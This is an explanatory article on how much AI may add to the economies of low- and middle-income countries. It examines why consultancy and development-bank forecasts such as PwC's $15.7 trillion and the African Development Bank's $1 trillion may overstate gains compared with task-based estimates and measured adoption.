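# The economic gains from AI in low- and middle-income countries: estimates, measurements and why some are thought too high

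## What the estimates measure and how they are made

About 6.8 billion people live in low- and middle-income countries, those below the World Bank's high-income line, from Burundi to Brazil. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, development banks, consultancies and UN agencies have published estimates of what artificial intelligence (AI) will add to these economies, usually as percentage points of growth, dollars of output or numbers of jobs. Other researchers have measured what happens when people in these countries' schools, clinics, small businesses and call centres use AI tools. Their findings are much smaller in scale and often concern something other than national income, so comparing them with the economy-wide estimates takes care.

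Institutions that study the same countries have reached conclusions that sound opposed. In the foreword to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, published in August 2026, the bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, called AI "a lifeline" that these countries "should grasp before it slips away". Eight months earlier, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) had released *The Next Great Divergence*. UNDP's chief economist for Asia and the Pacific, Philip Schellekens, told reporters in Geneva that "AI is heralding a new era of rising inequality between countries", according to Arise News' *UN report warns AI may widen gap between developed and developing countries*. The UNDP report's title refers to the nineteenth century. According to the report, there was almost no income gap between world regions in 1800, but the industrialised powers were far ahead by 1900.

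The two positions overlap more than the quotations suggest, and part of the disagreement is about which quantity matters. UNDP's press statement, *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025), includes a projection that AI could lift annual growth in Asia and the Pacific by around 2 percentage points. The World Bank (2026) warned in its own announcement that without deliberate action, AI could widen the gaps between countries.

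### The terms

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what a country produces in a year, minus the value of the inputs used up in producing it. Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain, and economists usually attribute a rise in it to better technology or organisation.

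Suppose a nurse at a rural clinic sees 30 patients a day. If the clinic buys a second ultrasound machine and she then sees 36, her labour productivity has risen by a fifth, but total factor productivity (TFP) may not have changed, because the clinic is using more capital. If she sees 36 with the same equipment in the same hours, TFP has risen too.

Exposure is the share of a health worker's tasks that AI could technically do or help with, whether or not she uses it. It includes writing up records but not dressing a wound. Adoption means that she does use it, either shallowly (a chatbot now and then) or deeply (the clinic reorganises its day around the tool). AI augments her work when it suggests a diagnosis that she then checks, and automates part of it when it writes the referral letter in her place. To get any benefit from AI, she needs complements such as a charged phone, a signal, some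 training, a model with information on which drugs the local pharmacy stocks, and a manager who lets her change how she works. If the pharmacy has run out of malaria drugs, that shortage is the binding constraint, meaning the one that limits the outcome, and a quicker diagnosis changes little until the pharmacy restocks.

### From a tool to national income

Several things have to happen between a capable model and a richer country, and different kinds of study observe different ones.

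| Link | What has to happen | Studies that observe it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | The AI can do the task | Benchmarks (standardised tests of a model) and exposure scores |
| Adoption | The worker can reach the tool and uses it | Surveys of people and firms; usage data |
| Output | The time saved yields more or better work | Randomised trials, which hand out the tool by lot |
| Firm or service | The shop, school or clinic as a whole does better | Longer trials that follow profits, learning or health; company accounts |
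| Economy | The gains add up across the country | Economic models, and in time the national accounts |

The links roughly multiply, which is why skipping one matters so much. Suppose AI could help with 20% of all working time in a country, a quarter of the workers concerned use it, and it saves them 30% of that time. The saving is 1.5% of the country's working time. If half of that turns into extra output, the gain is 0.75%. An estimate that took everyone to be a user, and every saved hour to be a productive one, would come out at 6%, eight times as high, from the same facts about the technology. (The numbers are only an illustration.)

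An AI tool that does well on a test may not do well in a clinic. The World Bank describes a screening tool for diabetic eye disease that rejected more than 20% of the images nurses took, because the lighting in their clinics differed from that in its training data. Exposure scores are even less direct evidence of how AI performs in practice. Experts or a language model go through a list of an occupation's tasks and judge which ones AI could speed up. The lists describe jobs as they are today, so the scores miss new tasks that AI may create and can be too low as well as too high.

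Rich and poor countries differ most in adoption. In April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, against 0.7% in low-income countries. The World Bank puts that gap at 36 times, while the gap in exposure is only about 3 times. The usage figures come from web traffic, count devices rather than people and are more than a year old, so the 36-fold gap is approximate. They also leave out people without internet access, and counting them would widen the gap. UNDP reports that nearly 70% of the world's 1.2 billion AI users live in developing countries, even though usage in many low-income countries is close to 5%. Both can be true because most of the world's people live in developing countries, and the populous middle-income ones account for much of the use.

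Missing complements explain a good deal of this. In sub-Saharan Africa, according to an essay in the development newsletter Under Development, about 600 million people have no electricity, 13% of the population lives outside mobile broadband coverage, and another 60% has coverage but does not use it. For the poorest fifth, an entry-level internet device costs about 99% of a month's income. The essay argues that even a very useful technology may not attract investment in its complements, because electricity has been useful for 140 years without reaching those 600 million people, and because an investor who supplies only one of several missing complements earns little. This argument seems right for power lines but is less convincing for tools that run over an ordinary phone call or text message, which need far fewer complements.

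Randomised trials give the clearest evidence on output because they assign the tool by chance. The World Bank collects studies of white-collar tasks with gains from about 6% to 88%, but these figures measure different outcomes. The 88% comes from a survey that asked software developers how productive they felt, and the 6% from ratings of how novel and useful a piece of creative writing was. Other studies found a 15% rise in the output of customer-support agents and a 12% saving of time on email, which raises output only if workers do something useful with the time saved.

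Measured gains are smaller for whole firms than for single tasks. A study of 12,000 European firms, which the bank also reports, attributes an average 4% rise in labour productivity to AI adoption. This figure is only loosely comparable with the task figures because a firm does many things that AI does not affect, which is also why the gain is smaller. Firms also have to reorganise. Under Development describes an experiment in which Indian textile firms received free, hands-on management consulting. Productivity rose 17%, but slowly, and most of the firms had never adopted the same practices on their own, although they were freely available. An AI adviser recommends changes but leaves the owner to carry them out.

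Even a real gain for a firm may not be a gain for the economy. If a shopkeeper uses AI to write better advertisements and draws customers away from the shop across the road, her sales rise, but total sales in the town may not. A trial that compares her with shopkeepers who lack the tool will record the whole increase. Economists can estimate the effect on the whole economy only with a model or years of national accounts. To build a model, they have to assume values for relationships that nobody has measured in the country concerned, often using trial results from other places. The World Bank, though optimistic about AI, concedes that definitive evidence of AI speeding up economic growth "is hard to find".

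### Where people in poor countries work

In low-income countries about 57% of workers are in agriculture and a third in services, according to Under Development; in high-income countries the shares are 3% and roughly 74%. The 57% matches an International Labour Organization (ILO) series, reproduced in IndexMundi's *Low income*, that falls from 66% in 1991 to 56.9% in 2019, or about a third of a percentage point a year. On that trend, the share today is probably a little lower. The figure is also uncertain because the ILO fills in missing countries with a model, and Our World in Data repeats the ILO's warning that these imputed values are highly uncertain and unfit for ranking countries. The series also classifies workers by industry, so a bookkeeper on a tea estate counts as an agricultural worker although AI could help with most of her work.

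The World Bank reports that in low-income and lower-middle-income countries, almost 90% of workers are in businesses with fewer than 10 people, and more than half work for themselves. Most jobs there are informal, meaning they come without adequate social security, legal protection or safety rules. The UN Statistics Division's *Decent work and employment* puts the informal share of jobs at nearly nine in ten for sub-Saharan Africa and the least developed countries in 2024.

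Most AI tools so far help with reading, writing, calculating and coding, so they have less to help with in a farming economy. The World Bank estimates that AI could enhance about one in six jobs in developing economies, but this figure counts every job equally, while GDP weighs work by its value. A clerk in a capital city usually produces more, in money, than a subsistence farmer, so the share of output that AI could enhance can be larger than the share of workers.

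Saved time is also worth less to some people than to others. An employer can use a saved hour to cut the payroll or fill a bigger order, but a woman who sells vegetables alone at a market earns more from it only if more customers come.

The bank's survey of AI use in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand found that 20% of firms had recently used a chatbot, compared with 34% in the United States. It covered formal firms with at least five workers in manufacturing, construction and services, so it left out farms, informal traders and the self-employed. None of the six countries is low-income. The survey is a useful measure of adoption among established businesses in middle-income countries, but it is almost no guide to AI use by the typical worker in Malawi or Niger.

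A serious argument for larger gains is that poor countries have few experts. Sub-Saharan Africa had 2.9 physicians per 10,000 people in 2019, against a world average of 16.7, so a tool that lets a nurse do part of a doctor's work may be worth far more there than in Geneva. Much of the World Bank's optimism rests on this argument. Exposure counts cannot capture such gains because they cover only the jobs that people already hold. Under Development replies that such a gain "matters quite a bit for human welfare" without necessarily making a country more prosperous.

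### Welfare, GDP and catching up

People's lives can improve while GDP barely moves. M-Pesa, the Kenyan service for sending money by phone, is the standard example. It lifted an estimated 194,000 households out of poverty, about 2% of the country. But the research group Rethink Priorities notes in *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) that the evidence is considerably weaker that mobile money raised productivity across the economy, since most people used their accounts to make payments rather than to build up capital. GDP can also miss improvements in public services, because statisticians in many countries value these services at what they cost to provide. If a nurse sees 36 patients instead of 30 on the same salary, measured GDP may not change.

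A claim about welfare is overstated when it treats an AI tool's reach or accuracy as the outcome. AI-enabled ultrasound lets a midwife spot a dangerous pregnancy, but the mother still needs a surgeon, blood and electricity within reach. A claim about GDP is overstated when it skips a step between AI and output, for instance by assuming that workers whose jobs are exposed to AI use it. It is also overstated when it ignores costs. A subscription that a firm buys from an American AI company, for example, is an import and has to be subtracted from the gain. The same estimate can be too high for GDP and too low for welfare.

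Convergence, or poorer countries catching up with richer ones, depends on how much the richer ones gain too. In the World Bank's most optimistic scenario for the 2020s, AI raises potential growth (the rate an economy can sustain) from 4.1% to 4.9% a year in developing economies and from 1.2% to 3.6% in advanced ones. Over ten years, those rates would leave output about 8% higher than without AI in developing economies and about 26% higher in advanced ones. Developing economies would still grow faster, but their lead would shrink from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3. Their lead in growth per person is smaller, with or without AI, because their populations grow faster. The scenario is therefore consistent with both Gill's lifeline and Schellekens's warning.

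The World Bank's best-known line is that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. In the report's foreword, this refers to extending medical, legal, educational and farming services to people who lack them. It is a claim about welfare, and reading it as a growth forecast would overstate the bank's own best case many times over. The scenario holds adoption at current rates, and the bank attributes about two-thirds of the difference in productivity gains between the two groups to adoption. How much AI slows convergence therefore depends heavily on how quickly people and firms in poorer countries adopt it.

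## Forecasts that AI will add trillions of dollars

Politicians and executives who talk about AI in poorer regions often quote a total in trillions of dollars. Many of these totals come from one calculation, published five years before ChatGPT was released. In *Sizing the prize* (2017), the accounting and consulting firm PwC estimated that AI could make the world economy up to 14% larger in 2030, a gain of $15.7 trillion. The consultancy BCG still uses the figure in *Scaling Up Africa's AI Future*, writing that AI "is expected to contribute" almost $16 trillion by 2030, with only 10% of it going to the Global South.

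### How PwC got to $15.7 trillion

PwC explained its method in a technical report, *The macroeconomic impact of artificial intelligence* (2018). In its baseline, which extends past trends in population, capital and technology, world GDP rises from about $75 trillion in 2016 to $114 trillion in 2030. The $15.7 trillion is output above that baseline in 2030 alone.

About $6.6 trillion of the gain comes from higher productivity. There were no long-run data on AI use, so PwC looked at how much software, computer hardware and machinery workers had between 1997 and 2015. It chose one country to represent each region and estimated how labour productivity changed with this equipment. When equipment per worker rose by 1%, productivity rose by 0.94% in China, 0.51% in the United States and 0.10% in Argentina, which represented all of Latin America. The Argentine result was statistically indistinguishable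 from zero, but PwC used such results as its best guess. It also replaced negative results with zero. That biases the total upwards, though probably not by much, since only two of the industry results were negative and both were tiny. A more serious weakness is that firms tend to buy equipment when business is good, so part of the link may be due to higher output leading to more equipment. AI may also affect productivity quite differently from older software and machines.

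PwC then multiplied these ratios by the amount of AI it expected each worker to have in 2030. It projected that amount from past spending and a forecast of which jobs machines would take over. In this part of the calculation, PwC therefore treats spending on AI as a cause of the gain but does not subtract the cost of the AI.

The other $9.1 trillion, well over half of the global total, comes from consumers and rests on expert ratings and on what shoppers say they would pay. With the research organisation Fraunhofer, PwC rated nearly 300 uses of AI from 1 to 5 for how far they would personalise products, improve them or save buyers time, starting from the average product in a developed economy. To turn the ratings into money, PwC used a survey in which consumers said they would pay about 25% more for personalised goods such as clothes, furniture and holidays. It had no comparable evidence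 for quality, so it asked its own economists in Britain for the smallest effects they thought reasonable. PwC then put these estimates into a computable general equilibrium model, a set of equations for how households, firms and governments trade with one another. In the model, better products attract new firms, competition lowers prices and people buy more.

PwC assumed that adoption would start slowly, speed up and then level off, and that regions with lower scores on an international innovation index would take longer. If every region reached its 2030 level of adoption ten years late, the gain in 2030 would be $11.2 trillion. PwC calls this the minimum across its scenarios, but it used the same productivity ratios in all of them. Estimates that start from measured time savings, such as the economist Daron Acemoglu's for the United States, are far lower.

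The most important assumption for poor countries is that nobody adopts AI in the model's seventh region, which combines Africa, Oceania and the rest of Asia, including India. PwC lacked data on these countries, and their gain of $1.2 trillion, or 5.6% of GDP, comes entirely from trade with countries that do use AI. PwC acknowledged this limitation and gave it as one reason why its global total might be too low. Yet its slides for *Sizing the prize* attributed developing countries' smaller gains to "much lower rates of adoption", which it had not estimated for this region. The best-known forecast therefore contains no estimate of the effects of using AI in nearly all of Africa and South Asia, and could be much too low for India and too high for Niger.

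The totals look smaller when expressed as annual growth. World GDP grows by about 3.0% a year in PwC's baseline and by 4.0% with AI, so the $15.7 trillion gain amounts to 1 percentage point a year. In the region that includes Africa and India, a 5.6% gain over 14 years amounts to 0.4 points a year. With that gain, a country that would have produced $1,000 per person in 2030 would produce $1,056.

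PwC's more recent *AI can potentially boost global GDP by up to 15 percentage points* (2025) gives a gain of about the same size as the old estimate, but for 2035 instead of 2030. The new model also covers climate risks and energy use, so the later date isn't simply a correction. GDP figures for 2030 won't show whether the old estimate was right, because it left out any technology that nobody had conceived of by 2017 and held everything else in the world economy constant.

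### Potential value and forecasts

A potential value is what AI would be worth if everyone who could use it did. A forecast also requires estimates of how many people will use it, by when and with what results. PwC's estimate has elements of both, because it includes a path of adoption but reports the result as an "up to" figure. The summary of the technical report describes world GDP as "up to 14% higher", but a table comparing PwC's work with its competitors' states that "Global GDP will be 14% higher". The World Economic Forum (2017) also used "will" in the web address of its article on the study.

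*The economic potential of generative AI*, published by the consultancy McKinsey in 2023, gives a purer estimate of potential value. It puts 63 uses of generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, at $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year. According to the newsletter item *Economic Forecast*, this is the value those uses would create if companies applied them globally. The estimate is not for any particular year. The National (2023) describes it as equivalent to corporate profits, which are only one part of GDP. The study also contains something closer to a forecast. Generative AI could add 0.1 to 0.6% a year to labour productivity growth through 2040, depending on how fast people adopt it. This sixfold range gives a better idea of the uncertainty than the dollar estimate does.

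In 2025 McKinsey applied the approach to Africa. Its report *Leading, not lagging* estimated that deploying generative AI at scale could be worth $61 billion to $103 billion to the continent "if institutions can address barriers". Semafor's *Africa could unlock $103B using generative AI, report finds* (2025) included that condition. The South African newspaper Mail & Guardian also described the African figure as a potential gain, but it said generative AI "already contributes" $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion to the global economy every year, a range McKinsey had given as potential value.

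Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues (2023) at the investment bank Goldman Sachs estimated in *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth* that AI "could eventually" raise annual world GDP by 7%, if generative AI "delivers on its promise". Later in 2023 the bank forecast when the gains would come. The boost to growth would stay at or below 0.1 percentage points until 2027 in the United States, and until some time between 2028 and 2032 in other developed markets and the more advanced emerging ones, The National reported. By 2034 it would reach 0.4 points in the United States but only 0.2 in advanced emerging markets, according to Goldman Sachs' *AI may start to boost US GDP in 2027*. The bank's economists thought that AI could automate about 25% of work tasks in advanced economies and 10 to 20% in emerging ones. AI can do far more now than in 2023, so these shares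 may well be too low. Even so, the 0.2-point forecast was more useful to a government in a middle-income country than the 7% estimate, because it had a date and applied to economies like its own.

### The African Development Bank's $1 trillion

The African Development Bank published the newest of the large estimates for Africa in December 2025. *Africa's AI Productivity Gain* projects that the continent's GDP will reach $4.23 trillion in 2035 on its current path and $5.23 trillion with AI.

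The bank's report assumes that AI will add $25 trillion to the world economy by 2035 and that Africa's share will be 4%, according to theGBJournal's *Artificial Intelligence could generate up to US $1 trillion in additional GDP* (2025). Multiplying the two gives the $1 trillion difference. The baseline is in 2015 dollars, so the $1 trillion can be added to it only if the $25 trillion is also in 2015 dollars. The source of the $25 trillion is unclear, but it is close to the top of a McKinsey range for all kinds of AI, $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year, which O'Sullivan (2023) reported in *AI's Economic Potential Could Reach $25.6 Trillion, McKinsey Predicts*. If the figure comes from that range, the African estimate is a share of a potential value and depends on the same conditions.

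The assumed 4% share matters even more. The African Development Bank calls it a fair share, but Africa produces just under 3% of world GDP today, so the bank is assuming that Africa will gain more from AI, relative to the size of its economy, than the rest of the world. The bank's own index of readiness for AI suggests the opposite. Africa scores 32 out of 100, against 68 for the G20 economies, and only 22 on computing and digital infrastructure. In a less favourable scenario, in which pilot projects multiply but never grow, the bank lowers Africa's share to 1%, which reduces the gain to a quarter as much, or about $250 billion.

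The bank attributes 20% of the $1 trillion, or $200 billion, to agriculture, 14% to wholesale and retail, 9% to manufacturing, 8% to finance and 7% to health. According to MEXC, it picked these five industries with a scoring model that used their share of GDP, their digital readiness and their importance for the UN's development goals. The bank appears to have divided up the total rather than estimated each industry's gain separately, so the amounts are not evidence that AI raises harvests or shop sales by that much. The multiplication also does not subtract costs such as data centres, training and imported software.

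The African Development Bank's $1 trillion forecast is extraordinarily high when expressed as a growth rate. A gain of 24% over ten years means about 2 extra percentage points of growth every year, while the World Bank's most optimistic scenario for developing economies adds 0.8 points. McKinsey's estimate for Africa is about a tenth of the African Development Bank's, although it covers only generative AI and is based on today's smaller economy. The table spreads each gain evenly over its period. McKinsey's figure for Africa has no date, so the table uses ten years for comparison.

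| Estimate | Gain in GDP or value | Period | Extra growth a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PwC, world | up to 14% | 2016–2030 | 1.0 points |
| PwC, Africa, Oceania and rest of Asia | 5.6% | 2016–2030 | 0.4 points |
| Hatzius and colleagues, world | 7% | about ten years | 0.7 points |
| McKinsey, Africa, generative AI only | 2–3% | ten years | 0.2–0.3 points |
| African Development Bank, 1% share | 6% | 2025–2035 | 0.6 points |
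| African Development Bank, 4% share | 24% | 2025–2035 | about 2 points |

### How Africa came to be promised $1.5 trillion

Another African figure, $1.5 trillion by 2030, has spread more widely than any of these but has almost no evidence to support it. *Microsoft Believes AI Can Truly Inject $1.5 trillion into Africa's Economy* (Oluka, 2024) reports that Vera Songwe, as head of the UN Economic Commission for Africa, argued that the continent could expand its economy by that amount if it captured 10% of an AI market worth $15.7 trillion in 2030. But $15.7 trillion is PwC's estimate of extra GDP, not of the sales of AI that a region could win a share of. The UN's trade and development body expects the actual market for AI to reach $4.8 trillion in 2033, according to Chambers' *Building Africa's AI Advantage*. PwC attributed only $1.2 trillion of its estimate to Africa, India, the rest of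 developing Asia and Oceania together.

Later statements of the forecast dropped the condition that Africa capture a 10% share. In October 2024 Google's director for West Africa, Olumide Balogun, told a summit in Abuja that AI could contribute up to $1.5 trillion to Africa's GDP by 2030, according to Ecofin Agency's *AI Could Add $1.5 Trillion to Africa's GDP by 2030* (2024). Four months later an African Union press release, *Africa at the Forefront of AI Revolution* (2025), put the gain at up to "$1.5 trillion, or 6% of the continent's GDP, by 2030". Those two figures are inconsistent, because if $1.5 trillion were 6% of Africa's GDP, that GDP would be $25 trillion, about eight times what it is. The 6% probably comes from PwC's estimate of 5.6% for the whole mixed region that includes Africa. Microsoft's government affairs director for Africa, Akua Gyekye, made a similar mistake by presenting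 the region's full $1.2 trillion as Africa's own gain, as reported in Leadership's *How Africa can tap into $15.7trn AI global market*.

The German software company SAP restored the condition about 10% of the global market in the first sentence of *AI projected to add $1.5 trillion in Africa by 2030* (2025), but left it out of the headline. SAP had surveyed 100 respondents for the report, according to the Telecoms Chamber's *AI to Contribute $1.5 Trillion to Africa's Economy by 2030*. Such a survey can't produce an estimate of a continent's GDP, though it can show which skills employers find scarce.

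The GSMA, which represents mobile operators, published an even larger estimate, that AI could add $2.9 trillion to Africa's economy by 2030. It took the figure from a programme called AI4D Africa, according to Capacity's *GSMA report highlights AI's potential for Africa's growth* (2024). The sum is nearly as much as Africa now produces in a year. The same GSMA report valued Africa's current AI market at $400 billion, according to TelecomTV's *AI could boost Africa's economy by $2.9tn by decade's end*. That is about twice the UN's figure for the whole world in 2023. In October 2025 Kate Kallot, the founder of the data infrastructure company Amini, turned the estimate into a firm prediction, saying that AI will add $2.9 trillion over the next five years, Fortune (2025) reported.

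### Who pays for the forecasts

Nearly every organization that publishes these forecasts has something to sell or finance. PwC wrote that it was using the findings to help its clients. McKinsey's African report draws on its work for clients there. On the first page of Briggs (2023), *The Economic Potential of Generative AI*, Goldman Sachs warned that it seeks business with companies it covers and "may have a conflict of interest". SAP, Google and Microsoft sell AI products. The African Development Bank commissioned its study from the consulting firm Bazara Tech and said in the press release that it was ready to invest in the actions the study recommends.

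Commercial interests don't always produce high estimates. PwC cites a 2016 study by the consultancy Analysis Group, funded by Facebook, that put AI's impact at $1.49 trillion to $2.95 trillion over ten years, or well under 1% of world output a year. Mastercard's *AI in Africa to top $16.5B by 2030* gives the headline figure from a paper on Africa's AI market that the payments company sponsored. That figure is about 1% of the $1.5 trillion that SAP gave for the same year, though the comparison is loose because Mastercard's figure is the size of a market and SAP's is a gain in GDP. Sponsorship may have more influence on which estimates people repeat than on the estimates themselves, since a company that sells AI has little reason to quote a result as low as Analysis Group's.

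### Do the scenarios guide investment?

The African Development Bank's defence is that it never meant the $1 trillion as a prediction. The bank wrote in its report that the gain "is not guaranteed" and depends on data, computing power, skills, trust and capital all improving together. In the bank's press release, *Africa's Artificial Intelligence (AI) Revolution* (2025), Nicholas Williams, a manager at the bank, described the report as a list of key actions that shows where to start. This is a reasonable aim, because governments have to plan for uncertain outcomes and a favourable scenario can show them what to build. The bank also deserves credit for publishing a $250 billion scenario alongside the $1 trillion one. But its press release is headlined "projects $1 trillion", and the news site WeeTracker went further in *AI Boom On Track To Supply USD 1 T GDP Boost* (2025).

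The estimate is a weak guide to investment, however. A finance minister with $100 million to spend needs to know whether it would do more in power lines, teacher training or a data centre. The $1 trillion figure doesn't help, because the arithmetic behind it doesn't link a better score on skills or computing to a larger gain. The calculation gives Africa a 1% share if the five conditions fail and 4% if they all hold. The readiness index is more useful because it at least shows where each country is furthest behind.

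Crediting the whole $1 trillion to AI also overstates what the technology does, because part of the gain would come from the policies meant to make it possible. The baseline assumes modest reforms and investment at current levels, whereas the AI scenario assumes much better infrastructure, a more skilled workforce and more capital. These improvements would raise output even if nobody used AI, as electricity and schooling have done elsewhere.

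A potential value can still be useful as an upper limit. If even full adoption would bring little, a government can spend its money elsewhere. McKinsey's African figure can be used this way, at least for the uses of generative AI it counts. PwC's regional figure can't, because it leaves out local adoption, and neither can the African Development Bank's, which would be 25% higher if the Bank had chosen a share of 5%.

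The bank's plan includes some targets that can be checked. By December 2026 it wants the first $4 billion for an African AI fund, two shared data centres under construction and 5,000 certified machine-learning engineers. Meeting these targets would show that the preparations are on schedule, but not that they will yield $1 trillion.

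## National productivity estimated from tasks

Other economists start with the time AI saves on a single task, such as drafting a letter, and calculate how much savings of that size would add to a whole economy. Their results are far below the trillions that consultancies estimate. The method is simple enough that a reader can change one input and see how the result changes.

### Hulten's theorem

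The method relies on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. When a task becomes cheaper to do, a country's total factor productivity (TFP) rises by the saving multiplied by the task's share of GDP. Suppose bookkeeping accounts for 2% of GDP and AI cuts its cost by 10%. The country can then produce everything it did before with 0.2% fewer resources, so TFP goes up by about 0.2%. Adding up all the tasks in which people use AI gives the general formula:

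TFP gain ≈ share of GDP in the affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks

The proportional gain is Σ sᵢcᵢ, where sᵢ is task i's share of GDP and cᵢ is the proportional saving in that task.

The formula leaves out the later effects of bookkeepers looking for other work and prices changing. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2024) explains why this is reasonable for small changes. In a competitive economy, workers and machines are already employed where they earn the most, so moving a few of them adds almost nothing to output. The theorem also assumes constant returns to scale, so twice the inputs yield twice the output.

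The effects of large changes are harder to estimate. A shop needs both bookkeeping and deliveries, so if bookkeeping becomes almost free, it shrinks to a tiny share of the shop's costs. Further savings on bookkeeping are then worth very little, and a calculation that still uses the old share will overestimate the gain.

### Acemoglu's estimate for the United States

Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied the formula to the United States over ten years, using these inputs:

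| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of work, weighted by wages, that AI could do or help with | 20% | Scores for the tasks in each occupation |
| Part of that work in which AI would save more than it costs | 23% | A study of computer vision |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | Two studies, of office writing and customer support |
| Saving in total costs | 14.4% | The labour saving, adjusted for labour's share of costs in each industry |

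Multiplying 20% by 23% gives 4.6% of the economy. A saving of 14.4% on that 4.6% raises TFP by 0.66% over the whole decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. GDP rises a little more, by 0.93 to 1.16%, because firms also buy more equipment. Acemoglu points out that people pay for that equipment by consuming less, so the extra GDP does not make them better off.

The 23% is the weakest of the four inputs. It is an estimate for software that interprets images, but Acemoglu applied it to all exposed work, most of which involves words and numbers. A firm often has to pay for a vision system built for one purpose, whereas a chatbot comes ready-made, so the share of language tasks in which AI pays for itself could be much higher. Acemoglu tested a further fall in the price of AI chips and, separately, a larger saving for programmers, and the gain stayed at around 0.9% in both cases.

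Acemoglu thought even 0.66% was probably too high, because the studies behind the 27% looked at tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Such tasks have a clear measure of success and a simple link between the worker's actions and the result. Diagnosing a patient with several illnesses has neither. Acemoglu classed at most 73% of the exposed work as easy and assumed that savings in the rest would be a quarter as large, which lowers the ten-year gain to 0.53%. He described these assumptions as speculative.

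### What the task studies measured

More studies of task savings have appeared since, and the World Bank's *AI's Economic Impact* (2026), a chapter of its *World Development Report*, lists nine of them. Eight cover office work such as consulting, programming and forecasting, the ninth covers taxi driving, and none covers farming, market trading or building. Albert, Selcuk and Vasishtha (2026) report in the World Bank bulletin *Global Monthly July 2026* that most of the evidence comes from advanced economies. Their one example from a poorer country is the customer-support study, which included agents in the Philippines.

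The largest gain on the list, 88% for software developers, is probably a misreading. The World Bank describes it as a percentage increase in perceived productivity and cites a post by GitHub, the software company that sells the coding assistant Copilot. The post, *Research*, reports a survey of more than 2,000 developers and gives the share who agreed with each statement. For example, 73% said that Copilot helped them stay focused, and 87% that it saved them mental effort on repetitive work. The 88% appears to be the share who felt more productive. If so, it does not measure how much more they produced, and would be the same whether each of them had gained 2% or 50%.

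GitHub also ran an experiment, which is better evidence. It randomly assigned 95 professional developers to write a small web server with or without Copilot. Those with Copilot took 1 hour 11 minutes on average, against 2 hours 41 minutes for the others. GitHub gives the gain as 55%, with a margin of error from 21% to 89%. The World Bank's list includes this result separately, as a 56% time saving, so two of its nine entries come from GitHub's research on its own product. The task was unusually well suited to AI because it was short and self-contained, and software could check the answer.

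The studies also use different units. Cutting a task from 161 minutes to 71 is a 56% saving of time, but it lets developers finish more than twice as many such tasks in a day, whereas the 15% for customer support is already a rise in output. Economists have to convert both percentages to cost savings before using them in Hulten's formula. They also have to include the cost of checking the AI's work and correcting its mistakes, which mostly doesn't arise in a timed exercise with a clear right answer.

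### Higher estimates with the same formula

Estimates of how much AI will add to annual productivity growth in the United States range from less than 0.1 to about 1 percentage point, with a median of 0.6, according to Albert and colleagues. Acemoglu's estimate is at the bottom of the range, and Aghion and Bunel's (2024), about 1 point a year of labour productivity growth, is near the top. By comparison, their figures imply that electricity added about 0.9 points a year to total factor productivity (TFP) growth in Europe once factories had adopted it, and that computers and the internet added about 0.5 points in the United States.

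Much of the disagreement is about how widely people will use AI. In the studies of the United States, the share of tasks that become more productive ranges from 5% to 15%, according to the World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026), by M. Ayhan Kose and Kersten Stamm. The size of the cost saving matters as much. If AI improves 5% of the economy's tasks and saves 14% of their cost, TFP rises by 0.7% over ten years. If it improves 15% and saves 40%, TFP rises by 6%, or about 0.6 percentage points a year. Both calculations use the same theorem, so it can't be used to determine which inputs are right.

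Filippucci and colleagues at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, based their AI adoption rates on how earlier technologies spread. In their 2025 study of the G7 economies, use of AI in the United States increases over ten years by 23% if it spreads like electricity, by 40% if it spreads like computers and the internet, and by 60% if it spreads like mobile phones. They also allowed for AI being able to do more when it works with other software. In the middle scenario, the gains in Italy and Japan are about half those in the United States because of slower adoption and a different mix of industries. Such a large gap between rich countries makes it hard to justify applying American estimates to poorer countries such as Kenya or Bangladesh.

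Acemoglu's figure now looks too low for the United States. The study of office writing used a 2022 version of ChatGPT, and current models can do far longer and harder tasks. Early measurements also suggest the figure is too low, though they are weak evidence. The World Bank cites a survey of 750 American finance chiefs whose answers imply that AI raised labour productivity in finance and high-skill services by 0.8 percentage points in 2025. It also cites the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's analysis, in which American labour productivity in 2026 was 2.2% above a forecast from January 2020. The bank attributes that difference to AI, but a forecast made just before the pandemic could have been wrong for many reasons.

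### Applying the formula to poorer countries

Acemoglu expected similar effects in other industrialised countries but wrote that those in the developing world were "harder to ascertain". The OECD paper *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues, 2025) split the calculation into exposure, adoption and the saving per task, and compared low-income and lower-middle-income countries with rich ones on each. The comparison is mostly qualitative and gives no overall estimate.

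Chaar and colleagues estimate that in rich countries, work in agriculture is about a third as exposed to AI as work in services. Poor countries have more farming and less finance, software and professional work, and this difference alone makes the gain about 40% smaller in low-income countries and 25% smaller in lower-middle-income ones. The true gap may be wider, because they used American exposure scores for each sector. A large American farm employs engineers and managers whose work AI can help with, while most farm work in Malawi is manual.

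Adoption is the bigger obstacle. In low-income countries, 59% of people have no formal schooling, and almost no AI chatbot users anywhere lack schooling. About 53% have no electricity. Many people lack both, so multiplying the percentages would exaggerate the problem. About three-quarters of workers in low-income countries are under 40, and younger people take up AI faster, but Chaar and colleagues calculate that this would raise adoption by only 5 to 10%.

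They found no clear reason to expect smaller savings per task in poor countries once people there do use AI. Less skilled workers often gain the most within an occupation, but a British study found similar gains at every level of education across a whole workforce. AI may bring a new call-centre agent closer to the level of an experienced colleague, but enabling a farm labourer to work as an accountant would require a much larger improvement.

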